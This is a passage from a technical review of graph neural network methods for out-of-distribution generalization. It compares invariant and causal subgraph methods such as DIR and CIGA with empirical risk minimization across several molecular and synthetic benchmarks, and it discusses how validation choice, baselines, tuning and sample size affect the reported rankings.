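The sufficiency metric from the 2025 paper can miss this leak. On networks trained to select irrelevant vertices, it rejected 99 per cent of the subgraphs from the digits but at most 3 per cent of those from the colored graphs. EST rejected all of the subgraphs from the digits and about half of those from the colored graphs. However, EST can reject a faithful subgraph only because the altered graph is unfamiliar to the network, and it cannot detect irrelevant parts in a subgraph that is too large.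 For example, GSAT had no rejections on the sentences because it extracted each sentence whole.

Comparing extracted subgraphs with a known motif does not show whether they determine the prediction. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues also trained networks whose subgraphs closely matched the parts that people had marked as relevant, while the predictions depended on attributes outside those subgraphs.

Some labels, such as whether blue vertices are in the majority, have no compact subgraph to extract. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) therefore adds a linear classifier to the subgraph method, so that the classifier can learn counting rules while the extractor finds motifs. On a dataset that combines the two, this raised a measure of faithfulness almost tenfold in some settings. It brought no clear gain on ordinary motif graphs, where the label doesn't depend on a counting rule.

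## Results against empirical risk minimization on realistic shifts

A subgraph method can be useful even if its subgraphs explain little, provided that it predicts better than ERM when the data shift. Papers that propose a method nearly always report that it beats ERM. Comparisons by researchers who aren't testing a method of their own are a better guide, and ERM does better in them.

### The GOOD benchmark

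Gui and colleagues compared ERM with nine other methods in 2022, seven of them on tasks that involve whole graphs. Besides IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO and DIR, they tested three methods from outside graph learning:

- DANN trains features from which a second classifier cannot tell the environment.
- Deep Coral makes the covariances of the features similar across environments.
- Mixup trains on averages of two graphs' vectors and labels.

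Gui and colleagues' GOOD benchmark has a covariate split and a concept split for each shifted feature. They say that two earlier benchmarks, WILDS and DrugOOD, contain only covariate shifts. In their experiments, they used the same GNN for every method on a given dataset.

Real molecules could not be edited to create an association between size and label, so the concept split of the HIV molecules by size includes each molecule in a set with a probability that depends on its size and label. Size therefore helps predict inhibition in training, but its association with inhibition is different in the test set.

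The table gives ROC-AUC on OOD molecules, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Scaffold, covariate | Size, covariate | Scaffold, concept | Size, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.58 ± 1.99 | 59.94 ± 2.86 | 72.33 ± 1.04 | 63.26 ± 2.47 |
| IRM | 67.97 ± 2.46 | 59.00 ± 2.74 | 72.59 ± 0.45 | 59.90 ± 3.15 |
| V-REx | 70.77 ± 1.35 | 58.53 ± 2.22 | 72.60 ± 0.82 | 60.23 ± 1.70 |
| GroupDRO | 70.64 ± 1.72 | 58.98 ± 1.84 | 73.64 ± 0.86 | 61.37 ± 2.79 |
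| DANN | 70.63 ± 1.82 | 58.68 ± 1.83 | 71.92 ± 1.23 | 65.27 ± 3.75 |
| Deep Coral | 68.61 ± 1.70 | 60.11 ± 3.53 | 72.97 ± 1.04 | 62.28 ± 1.42 |
| Mixup | 68.88 ± 2.40 | 59.03 ± 3.07 | 72.03 ± 0.53 | 64.87 ± 1.77 |
| DIR | 67.47 ± 2.61 | 57.11 ± 1.43 | 69.05 ± 0.92 | 72.61 ± 2.03 |

In every column, at least one of the seven alternatives beats ERM, but picking the best one after seeing the results gives them an advantage. In the first column, scores vary between runs by about 2 points, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.6. If all the methods were equally good, the best of seven would still score about 0.9 points above their true average. V-REx leads ERM by 1.19 points, only slightly more than that. On the covariate split by size, the seven alternatives average 58.78, more than a point below ERM.

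The results on PCBA are more precise. This dataset has 128 bioassays, and only 1.4 per cent of its labels are positive, so Gui and colleagues measured average precision. For each active compound, they took the share of actives among all compounds ranked at least as high, then averaged these shares. Guessing would score about 1.4 per cent. ERM scored 33.45 on ID molecules and 16.89 ± 0.55 on molecules with new scaffolds. IRM, V-REx, GroupDRO, DANN and Deep Coral all scored between 16.90 and 16.98 on the new scaffolds. The spreads are small enough for ten runs to rule out gains of more than about half a point for these methods, which is far less than ERM's drop of 16.56 points.

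GOOD has 16 OOD splits for graph classification, with four each for HIV, PCBA and synthetic motif graphs, and two each for colored digits and sentences. V-REx scored higher than ERM on ten of them, GroupDRO on nine, IRM on six and DIR on three. A method as good as ERM would score higher on about eight. The best alternative led by more than two points on only three splits. One was the covariate split of motif graphs by base, where V-REx scored 71.47 ± 2.75 and ERM 68.66 ± 3.43. When the motif graphs differed in size instead, V-REx scored 52.67, ERM 51.74 and DIR 50.41.

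The other two large gains came under concept shift, one for DIR on HIV molecules and one for IRM on sentences whose length predicts sentiment in training. IRM scored 77.47 ± 0.71 per cent on OOD sentences, compared with 72.43 ± 0.48 for ERM. On ID sentences, the same IRM networks scored 82.91 and the ERM networks 93.82, apparently because IRM gave up a shortcut that works in training, as it should. The gain depended on using OOD sentences to choose the training checkpoint. When ID sentences were used instead, IRM scored slightly below ERM.

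The concept splits in GOOD may be unfavorable to IRM and V-REx. Gui and colleagues gave all the training environments similar associations, because mixing opposite ones would weaken the shortcut. If the base of a motif graph matches the label 99 per cent of the time in one environment and 95 per cent in another, a classifier that uses the base has error rates of 1 and 5 per cent, with a variance of 0.0004. The variance was 0.01 in the two-environment example above that explained the penalties. GOOD therefore tests these methods with a weak signal, although the signal in real datasets may be no stronger.

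### DIR under two kinds of size shift

DIR beats ERM by 9.35 points under concept shift in molecule size, about nine times the standard error of the difference. Under covariate shift in size, DIR is 2.83 points worse than ERM. Gui and colleagues attribute this contrast to DIR's swaps, which weaken a correlation but do not create molecules of new sizes.

The ID scores support part of this explanation. ERM scored 80.86 with a random split and 88.05 on the ID molecules of the concept split, so it apparently gained about seven points from the association between size and label. DIR scored 79.40 and 79.19 in the same two settings, so it seems to have gained nothing from that association.

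DIR did not ignore scaffolds in the same way. When scaffold was the concept shift, its ID score rose from 79.40 to 83.28, slightly more than ERM's, and its OOD score was the lowest of the eight methods. On motif graphs whose bases predict the label in training, the kind of shift DIR was designed for, it scored only 72.14 ± 7.29 per cent, compared with 81.44 ± 0.45 for ERM. DIR does have an advantage on size, but a general argument about swapping does not explain why the advantage is confined to size.

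Some of DIR's low scores are not caused by distribution shift. On random splits, DIR scored 73.46 per cent on the motif graphs, against 92.09 for ERM, and 29.55 per cent on the colored digits, against 77.30 for ERM. DIR had trouble learning these tasks at all with the benchmark's networks and settings, so its OOD scores on them are weak evidence for or against swapping.

### Pretrained models on new scaffolds

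A newer benchmark, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested twelve models on 25 datasets. It compared ten of the models on two molecular datasets, BACE (inhibitors of an enzyme) and Tox21 (toxicity), using random and scaffold splits. Three of the ten were ordinary GNNs trained only on the task. The other seven were also trained on the task, after pretraining on other graphs from a shared collection of nine datasets.

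The table shows six of the ten models, with ROC-AUC averaged over five runs. GCN and GraphSAGE are ordinary GNNs. BGRL learns from graphs without labels, while GIT, UniGraph2 and OFA are meant to work across many graph tasks.

| Model | BACE, random | BACE, scaffold | Tox21, random | Tox21, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.5 ± 0.4 | 52.1 ± 0.6 | 78.5 ± 0.2 | 72.5 ± 0.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.7 ± 0.9 | 56.9 ± 0.9 | 80.9 ± 0.2 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
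| BGRL | 85.3 ± 0.8 | 61.7 ± 2.1 | 82.4 ± 0.3 | 76.0 ± 0.3 |
| GIT | 82.8 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.6 | 83.0 ± 0.4 | 76.0 ± 0.4 |
| UniGraph2 | 68.5 ± 2.1 | 56.7 ± 2.8 | 75.5 ± 1.6 | 70.2 ± 0.9 |
| OFA | 84.0 ± 1.3 | 66.6 ± 1.6 | 81.8 ± 0.5 | 75.5 ± 0.8 |

Guo and colleagues rank the models by how far their scores drop from the random split to the scaffold split. On BACE, GraphSAGE has the smallest drop (9.7 points), and on Tox21, UniGraph2 does (5.4 points). But UniGraph2 also has the lowest scaffold score of the ten models on Tox21. A model that scores poorly on the random split has little room to drop, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to which model to use.

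On both datasets, BGRL, GIT and OFA have the three highest scores on the random splits, which have no shift, and also on the scaffold splits. For molecules with new scaffolds, OFA scores 14.5 points above GCN on BACE, while the best models on Tox21 lead GCN by only 3.5. Replacing GCN with GraphSAGE, without pretraining, gains 4.8 points on BACE and 2.4 on Tox21. GCN is a weak baseline on BACE, where it scores only 64.5 even on the random split.

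Rankings change more when the type of shift changes. Guo and colleagues also tested models on classifying single vertices, where GraphMAE, another model pretrained without labels, lost the least performance on vertices with few neighbours. OFA lost the least when trained on papers published up to 2010 and tested on papers from 2017 onwards. They conclude that the choice of model should depend on the shift expected in use. Their benchmark does not include the invariance methods, so it cannot show whether those methods would improve on ordinary training or improve a pretrained network.

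### How much of the gap CIGA closes

In the paper that introduced CIGA, Chen and colleagues used DrugOOD, which draws on ChEMBL, a large database of bioassay results. It splits compounds by assay, scaffold or size. As in their synthetic tests, they also trained ERM on shuffled data, which gives a rough measure of how much a method recovers:

share of the gap closed = (method − ERM) / (ERM on shuffled data − ERM).

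The table applies it to version 2 of CIGA. The DrugOOD scores are ROC-AUC and the others are accuracy, all in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Split | ERM | CIGA, version 2 | ERM on shuffled data | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugOOD, assay | 71.79 ± 0.27 | 73.17 ± 0.39 | 85.56 ± 1.44 | 10% |
| DrugOOD, scaffold | 68.85 ± 0.62 | 69.70 ± 0.27 | 84.71 ± 1.60 | 5% |
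| DrugOOD, size | 66.70 ± 1.08 | 67.78 ± 0.76 | 85.83 ± 1.31 | 6% |
| Colored digits | 13.96 ± 5.48 | 44.91 ± 4.31 | 62.13 ± 0.43 | 64% |
| Sentences (SST5), degree | 43.89 ± 1.73 | 45.25 ± 1.27 | 48.18 ± 1.00 | 32% |
| Tweets, degree | 60.81 ± 2.05 | 64.45 ± 1.99 | 64.21 ± 1.77 | 107% |

On the drug data, CIGA closes a tenth of the gap or less. Its gain is several times the spread between runs on the assay split, but about equal to the spread on the size split. Version 1 gains less on all three splits and closes 1 to 7 per cent of the gap.

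These shares may be too low because the two ERM scores come from different test sets. If the size split's test molecules are harder to classify regardless of the training data, no method could reach 85.83 on them. If shift caused only half of the 19-point gap and harder molecules caused the rest, CIGA would have recovered 11 per cent of the recoverable half. Separating the two effects would require training a network partly on molecules like those in the test set and scoring it on that same test set.

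Most of the other methods in the comparison did no better than ERM on the drug data. On the size split, IRM scored 66.54, V-REx 66.33 and DIR 60.40. But Chen and colleagues made the environments for IRM and V-REx by dividing the training graphs at random, so their scores do not measure how well the penalties work with informative environments.

CIGA recovers far more on the colored digits. Color is a strong shortcut there, and ERM's score of 13.96 per cent is close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. IRM reached 31.58 ± 9.52, even though random environments cannot show that color is unreliable. Its penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by preventing overconfident predictions based on an easy feature. Part of CIGA's gain could also come from such an effect, because its contrastive term and extractor change how the network trains.

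On the tweets, CIGA scored slightly higher than ERM did on shuffled data, so the shuffled score is not an upper limit. Because the gap is only 3.4 points, chance can affect the share considerably.

### From small graphs to large ones

Chen and colleagues also tested CIGA on NCI1, NCI109, PROTEINS and DD, using the usual size split (smaller half against largest tenth). They report the Matthews correlation coefficient:

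(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Here TP and TN count the correct positive and negative predictions, and FP and FN count the wrong ones.

Accuracy would be misleading because a classifier can score well without finding any positives. Suppose that 19 of 100 molecules are positive, which is close to the proportion in NCI1's test set. A classifier that always answers "negative" has 81 per cent accuracy, but its coefficient is 0 by convention. A second classifier finds 10 of the 19 positives and wrongly marks 20 negatives as positive. It has only 71 per cent accuracy, but its coefficient is 0.24, about the level of the better methods in the next table.

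| Dataset | ERM | IRM | DIR | Densities with GIN | CIGA, version 1 | CIGA, version 2 | WL kernel | ERM on shuffled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 0.15 ± 0.05 | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.07 | 0.27 ± 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.32 ± 0.05 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.14 ± 0.01 | 0.13 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.37 ± 0.06 |
| PROTEINS | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.29 ± 0.11 | 0.40 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.39 ± 0.09 |
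| DD | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.08 | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.29 ± 0.08 | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Version 1 of CIGA closes 56 per cent of the average gap between ERM and ERM on shuffled data, a far larger share than it closes on the drug data. More than half of its total gain comes from PROTEINS. On DD, it beats ERM by only 0.02.

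The baseline is also uncertain. ERM scores 0.15 on NCI1 here, while plain GIN scored 0.25 and 0.19 in the two earlier experiments on this split. These baselines differ by up to 0.10, which is more than version 1's 0.07 gain over ERM.

The density model ranks second to CIGA on average, and its average was nearly the same (0.24) when Buffelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 runs. Bevilacqua and colleagues say that these four datasets violate their causal model, so their theorem cannot explain the result. Densities may simply be useful features for these graphs.

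The WL kernel, an older method that compares graphs by counting the patterns around their vertices, scores 0.39 on NCI1, higher than any of the neural networks, including ERM on shuffled data. On PROTEINS and DD, it does no better than guessing. An average over the four datasets can therefore hide large differences in which methods work on each.

### Molecular results reported since 2022

Papers on some later methods report much larger gains on molecules. Qiu and colleagues, who introduced IDG, compare methods on HIV, IC50 and EC50 molecules. The table gives ROC-AUC averaged over three runs.

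| Split | ERM | IRM | DIR | LIRS | IDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold | 69.55 ± 2.39 | 70.17 ± 2.78 | 68.44 ± 2.51 | 72.82 ± 1.61 | 73.24 ± 0.68 |
| HIV, size | 59.19 ± 2.29 | 59.94 ± 1.59 | 57.67 ± 3.75 | 66.64 ± 1.44 | 67.44 ± 2.32 |
| IC50, scaffold | 68.79 ± 0.47 | 67.22 ± 0.62 | 66.33 ± 0.65 | 69.78 ± 0.41 | 69.97 ± 0.31 |
| IC50, size | 67.50 ± 0.38 | 61.58 ± 0.58 | 62.92 ± 1.89 | 68.32 ± 0.33 | 69.02 ± 0.23 |
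| IC50, assay | 71.63 ± 0.76 | 71.15 ± 0.57 | 69.84 ± 1.41 | 72.56 ± 0.83 | 72.86 ± 0.54 |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.98 ± 1.29 | 63.86 ± 1.36 | 63.76 ± 3.22 | 68.17 ± 0.46 | 68.32 ± 0.46 |
| EC50, size | 65.10 ± 0.38 | 59.19 ± 0.83 | 61.56 ± 4.23 | 67.23 ± 0.54 | 68.03 ± 0.31 |
| EC50, assay | 67.39 ± 2.90 | 67.77 ± 2.71 | 65.81 ± 2.93 | 79.46 ± 1.58 | 80.54 ± 0.67 |

LIRS and IDG beat ERM on all eight splits, by averages of 3.9 and 4.4 points. More than half of each method's total gain comes from two splits, HIV by size and EC50 by assay.

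Progress on IC50 has been slow. The ERM scores in the 2025 comparison are so close to those in the CIGA paper that both papers probably used the same DrugOOD data. If so, we can use the earlier ERM scores on shuffled data to estimate how much of the gap between shifted and shuffled data each method closes. IDG closes about 7 per cent of this gap on the scaffold split, 8 per cent on the size split and 9 per cent on the assay split. CIGA closed 5, 6 and 10 per cent in 2022. EQuAD has the best assay score in the 2025 comparison (73.26 ± 0.47), which closes about 12 per cent.

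The older methods do as badly as they did in the independent benchmark, or worse. DIR scores below ERM on all eight splits, which agrees with its results on GOOD's covariate splits of molecules. IRM scores almost six points below ERM on both drug-binding size splits, and V-REx four to five points below. Qiu and colleagues attribute such losses to shifts too complex to divide into a few explicit environments. In that case, a penalty could force the network to discard useful features that happen to differ between badly chosen environments.

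Several of the recent papers are not independent tests of ERM, because their baseline scores almost certainly come from the same set of runs. The SNIGL paper also reports 69.55 ± 2.39 on HIV scaffolds, and *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* also reports 59.19 ± 2.29 on HIV sizes, so both the means and the spreads match to two decimals.

Other recent leads are small, including those that Halder and colleagues report for RIG and Zeng and Gan for MPAIACL.

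### Where invariant methods win

Invariant and causal methods beat ERM most clearly when ERM can rely on an irrelevant feature that predicts the labels well in training but not in the test set. The best example is the colored digits, where several methods with different objectives gain 20 points or more. Another is DIR's result on the HIV concept split by size, which is stronger evidence because the benchmark's creators had no stake in the method. In both cases, the test graphs also contain the kinds of structure that the network needs and was trained on.

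Molecules with new scaffolds may also have active groups that are rare or absent in training. In that case, even a perfect extractor could only pass the classifier a group it has not learnt to recognize. Qiu and colleagues assume that this does not happen, and state that no classifier can be expected to do well otherwise. A small gain on DrugOOD could therefore mean either that the method fails to find the invariant subgraph or that it finds the subgraph but has no training examples like it. The benchmarks cannot distinguish these explanations because nobody knows the molecules' true invariant subgraphs.

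The EC50 assay split shows that methods can also achieve large gains on real molecular data. EQuAD, LIRS and IDG all score about 80, roughly 12 to 13 points above ERM. Deep Coral, which extracts no subgraph, scores 72.08 ± 2.80, nearly five points above ERM. Something that varies between these assays evidently hurts ERM's performance, and aligning the features across environments removes part of the effect. On IC50, the same kind of split gives gains of less than two points, so knowing that a shift is by assay is not enough to predict whether a method will help.

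Recent results differ most on the smaller HIV molecules. In Qiu and colleagues' table, IDG beats ERM by 8.25 points, more than four times the standard error of the difference over three runs. That gain closes 38 per cent of the gap between ERM's score and the 80.86 that ERM reached with a random split in GOOD. In Zeng and Gan's comparison, also from 2025, MPAIACL beats ERM by only 0.45 points. ERM scores 59.19 in the first paper and 59.94 in the second, so a weak baseline cannot explain the difference. It is unclear whether IDG is the better method or the test conditions differ.

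## How evaluation choices change the ranking of methods

Papers that test the same method on the same split can still differ in how they run the test, and these differences can affect the results more than the choice of method. One difference is which checkpoint they use. Training produces a new version of the network, or checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and researchers keep the one that scores best on a set of validation graphs.

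### Which graphs choose the checkpoint

Gui and colleagues report two results for each method, one with checkpoints chosen on ID graphs and one with checkpoints chosen on OOD graphs. The table gives ROC-AUC on the OOD test molecules for the two size splits of the HIV data.

| Method | Concept, ID validation | Concept, OOD validation | Covariate, ID validation | Covariate, OOD validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
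| ERM | 44.75 | 63.26 | 58.41 | 59.94 |
| V-REx | 44.43 | 60.23 | 60.24 | 58.53 |
| DANN | 43.26 | 65.27 | 58.68 | 58.68 |
| Deep Coral | 47.56 | 62.28 | 59.72 | 60.11 |
| DIR | 68.33 | 72.61 | 56.88 | 57.11 |

On the concept split, switching between ID and OOD validation molecules changes ERM's score by 18.5 points. DIR's score changes by only 4.3 points, so its lead over ERM is 23.6 points with one validation set and 9.4 with the other. The other seven methods, including ERM, are within 5.4 points of one another with either set, but DANN goes from the lowest score of all eight methods with ID validation to the second highest with OOD validation.

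ERM scores 44.75, below the 50 expected from guessing. A network that relies on size would score below 50 when the test set reverses the association between size and label. ID validation cannot detect this reliance, because size still predicts the label in the ID validation set. In one run for which Gui and colleagues give training scores, the checkpoint chosen on OOD molecules fitted the training data better (99.97) than the one chosen on ID molecules (98.53), so OOD validation does not simply pick a less trained network.

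The differences are smaller on the covariate split, but they change ERM's rank. Five of the seven alternatives beat ERM with ID validation, but only Deep Coral does with OOD validation. V-REx goes from 1.8 points ahead of ERM to 1.4 points behind.

OOD validation raises ERM's score on 15 of GOOD's 16 OOD splits for graph classification. The gain exceeds five points on only three, all concept splits, so the validation rule matters most when the training data contain a misleading shortcut.

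A user can always hold out some ID graphs for validation. OOD validation requires labeled graphs from another condition, which the training data sometimes contains. For example, a user who expects smaller molecules can train on the larger ones and validate on the smallest. Imitating the concept split is harder because the user has to suspect that size is a misleading predictor of the label. A user who suspects this could resample the validation molecules so that size no longer predicts the label, but could also resample the training molecules the same way and perhaps not need an invariant method.

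Chen and colleagues used different kinds of validation data for different datasets. On NCI1 and the other three size splits, they held back a tenth of the small training graphs. On the colored digits, the validation graphs had the same reversed colors as the test graphs. CIGA's gains on these datasets therefore measure different things, since researchers can learn which shortcut will fail only from the colored-digit validation graphs.

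### ERM is not a single baseline

ERM is a training objective, so its score depends on the network trained with it. In their block-model task, Bevilacqua and colleagues used ERM to train GIN, GCN and PNA, each with three readouts. When all the training graphs had 20 vertices, all nine networks scored at least 0.97 on the ID validation graphs, but their scores on the test graphs ranged from 0.61 to 0.86. A researcher who chose a baseline by ID validation could therefore get a test score almost anywhere in that range.

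The choice of network probably explains much of the difference between the NCI1 results, where GIN scored 0.25 in the 2021 paper and ERM scored 0.15 in the CIGA paper. Chen and colleagues used the usual size split and the earlier paper's dropout rate, but their ERM baseline is a three-layer GCN with a mean readout. CIGA uses the same GCN, so 0.15 is the right comparison for measuring what its objective adds. Someone who only wants the best classifier for large molecules would also need to compare CIGA with GIN. Against GIN's 0.25, version 1 of CIGA (0.22) is behind and version 2 (0.27) leads by 0.02. Part of the difference must have another cause, since GIN scored only 0.19 when Buffelli and colleagues ran it 50 times.

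The density models in the CIGA table score 0.24 with GIN and 0.26 with RPGIN. Chen and colleagues explain how they implemented the other neural baselines but not these, so they may have copied the scores from the 2021 paper. If they did, the table compares density models built on GIN with an ERM baseline built on GCN, and omits the plain GIN that did about as well as the density models.

The colored-digit results lack an even simpler baseline, random guessing. Chen and colleagues' version has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, so guessing scores about 50 per cent, not the 10 per cent given in the previous section. Color matches the label in 85 per cent of the training graphs but 10 per cent of the test graphs. A classifier that used color alone would therefore score about 10 per cent on the test graphs, which is close to ERM's 13.96 per cent.

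Version 2 of CIGA scored 44.91 per cent, so it relied on color less than ERM did but still scored lower than random guessing would. By the measure used above, it closed 64 per cent of the gap between ERM and ERM on shuffled data, while random guessing would have closed 75 per cent. Any change that merely weakened learning could therefore raise a method's score in this test.

### When DIR's advantage disappears

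DIR beat ERM by six points on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9 in the paper that introduced it. In Chen and colleagues' rerun at the same bias, DIR scored 41.90 ± 9.39 and ERM scored 49.64 ± 4.63. DIR's score hardly changed from the original 39.87, but ERM's rose by 16 points. ERM's score on balanced data also rose by 16 points, so the pairing of motifs and bases is unlikely to explain the increase.

Several other things changed between the two experiments. Chen and colleagues generated new graphs and used 3,000 for testing, half as many as before. Their graphs average 45 vertices over all three sets, but this average doesn't show whether the test graphs are as large as the original ones. They trained a small GCN and kept DIR's published settings instead of retuning it for the new data.

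Chen and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the choice of checkpoint. They report that DIR's published code keeps the network from the last epoch, although the DIR paper describes selecting it by validation. In the rerun, they chose every method's checkpoint on validation graphs without the spurious pairing. This could have helped ERM if its original score also came from the last epoch, but the rerun also used new graphs and a new network, so its results do not isolate the effect of checkpoint choice.

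The rerun also leaves some doubt that ERM is better, because its 7.7-point lead has a standard error of 4.7 points with five runs per method. On the mixed version of the data with bias 0.33, DIR leads by 9.1 points, which is more than three standard errors. Across the six synthetic settings, DIR beats ERM in two and loses in four.

Spurious-Motif changes both the pairing of motifs with base graphs and the graph size between training and test, while GOOD's motif data test the two shifts separately. DIR still trails ERM when only the pairing changes, so larger test graphs cannot explain that gap. However, DIR also trails ERM on a random split of the same data, where there is no shift.

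### Small test sets and few runs

The PROTEINS test set has 112 graphs, and only 11 of them belong to the smaller class. If a classifier wrongly assigns ten of the other 101 graphs to this class, its Matthews correlation coefficient depends heavily on how many of the 11 it correctly identifies.

| Proteins found, out of 11 | Matthews correlation coefficient |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
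| 7 | 0.45 |

On this dataset, version 1 of CIGA scored 0.40 and ERM scored 0.22, which is equivalent to finding two or three more proteins. Ten runs on the same 112 graphs are not enough to show whether the advantage would hold for other large proteins.

Scores can vary between training runs even when the test set is large. Chen and colleagues trained on only the largest assay group in DrugOOD, a single environment, and tested on thousands of molecules. ERM scored 63.29 ± 2.67 and version 2 of CIGA scored 64.31 ± 0.92, a result they describe as maintaining state-of-the-art performance. With five runs each, CIGA's lead of 1.02 points has a standard error of about 1.3. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least this large more than 40 per cent of the time.

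In the same experiment, restricting the training data to one assay lowered ERM's score by 8.5 points, from the 71.79 it reached with all the training assays. The drop could come from fewer molecules or less varied ones, but either way it is several times larger than CIGA's 1.4-point gain over ERM with the full data.

### Equal tuning

Research on images had run into similar problems. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a common test bed with seven image datasets, each drawn from several domains. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), DomainBed demonstrated that carefully implemented ERM can match or exceed many specialized methods. Later comparisons should therefore take as much care with ERM as with the method being tested against it.

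GOOD follows this lesson in part. It gives each alternative the same network as ERM and tries three to eight values of the alternative's own settings on each split. ERM has no such settings, and Gui and colleagues fixed the learning rate, dropout and depth for all methods. The extra tuning favors the alternatives, which makes their failure to consistently beat ERM more convincing. But the fixed settings may favor ERM, since a method with an extractor may need a different learning rate or a longer warm-up.

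Chen and colleagues also gave all methods the same kind of network, and they used DomainBed's implementations of IRM and V-REx. But the methods had unequal numbers of settings to try:

- Version 2 of CIGA usually had seven values for one weight and four for another, or 28 combinations.
- DIR had four values for its penalty on datasets without published settings.
- IRM had five values, and V-REx used whichever value worked best for IRM.
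- ERM had no penalty to tune.

Choosing among more settings gives a method a real advantage if some settings are better than others. It doesn't by itself inflate the test score, provided the choice uses only validation graphs. Suppose a method's settings differ in true test performance with a standard deviation of one point, and validation always identifies the best. The best of 28 settings would then be about two points above the average setting, and the best of four about one. Many reported gains on molecules are no larger than this.

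Trying the same number of settings for each method would still give some methods more computing time than others. On DrugOOD's scaffold split, an epoch took 8 seconds for ERM, 46 for version 2 of CIGA and 107 for DIR. If every run had the same number of epochs, trying all 28 combinations for CIGA would take as long as about 160 ERM runs. With that much time, a researcher could try several networks, readouts and learning rates for ERM, or average the predictions of several ERM networks.

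Later papers do not follow DomainBed consistently. Several appear to reuse baseline scores, which saves computing time but means that the new method gets a fresh hyperparameter search while the baseline keeps the settings someone else chose.

### When a benchmark does not fit the method

A benchmark can also put an invariant method at a disadvantage by breaking the method's assumptions. Every guarantee depends on assumptions about what changes between training and test, and a real dataset may change in several ways at once. Gui and colleagues accept that some of the features they shift may be associated with the label, but argue that this doesn't matter for benchmarking because the shifts are large. That is reasonable for measuring how much accuracy a network loses, but not for testing a theorem that assumes there are no such associations.

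The training environments may also be uninformative. Gui and colleagues aim for environments that differ from one another in the same way as the test data differ from them, because no model can be expected to handle an unknown shift. In an extreme case, Chen and colleagues gave IRM and V-REx random halves of the training data as environments in the CIGA paper, which they liken to ordinary mini-batching. Unfair tests therefore occur in method papers too, where they usually disadvantage the competing methods.

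Some datasets may have no compact subgraph that determines the label, because the label depends on the whole molecule. If an invariant learning method only tied with ERM on such data, that would not contradict the theory.

The defence that a benchmark may violate a method's causal assumptions does not cover synthetic motif graphs, which are designed to satisfy them. DIR still loses to ERM on these graphs in several tests. If a loss on DrugOOD doesn't count because nobody knows whether the molecules satisfy the causal model, then a gain on DrugOOD is not evidence for the causal explanation either, though it may still be useful to a chemist. A chemist who cannot check the assumptions has to judge a method by how it performs on data like their own.

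### A test fair to both sides

A fairer test would generate graphs from a stated causal model and change one thing at a time. One version could change only the pairing of motifs and bases, another only the size of the bases, and a third could add label noise that favors the base, as in the PIIF example. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who study tabular data, similarly restrict their OOD comparison to test data from regions that the training data do not cover.

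Each version needs two reference scores. A network trained by ERM on the true motifs alone would show how much a perfect extractor could gain. If it did no better than ERM on whole graphs, an invariant method would have no room to improve on ERM. A classifier that guesses at random would provide the lower reference, which was missing for the colored digits. Real molecules don't come with known motifs, so they would need a separate test of whether the method helps, regardless of why.

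In a fair comparison, researchers would set the validation rule before training and report results for both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) validation. Methods that use environments would receive informative ones. Every method, including empirical risk minimization (ERM), would get the same computing time to tune its network, learning rate and other settings.

The runs should also be paired, with each method trained and tested on the same graphs in every run and new graphs generated for the next. Analyzing the difference within each pair would then remove the variation that comes from easy or hard graphs. If these differences had a standard deviation of four points, about 30 pairs would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of two points. Five pairs would give the same chance only for gains of more than five points.

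With one fixed test set, researchers can still compare predictions graph by graph. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 15 of the 112 PROTEINS test graphs, and the first is right on ten and the second on five. The first is 4.5 percentage points more accurate, but 15 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 30 per cent of the time.
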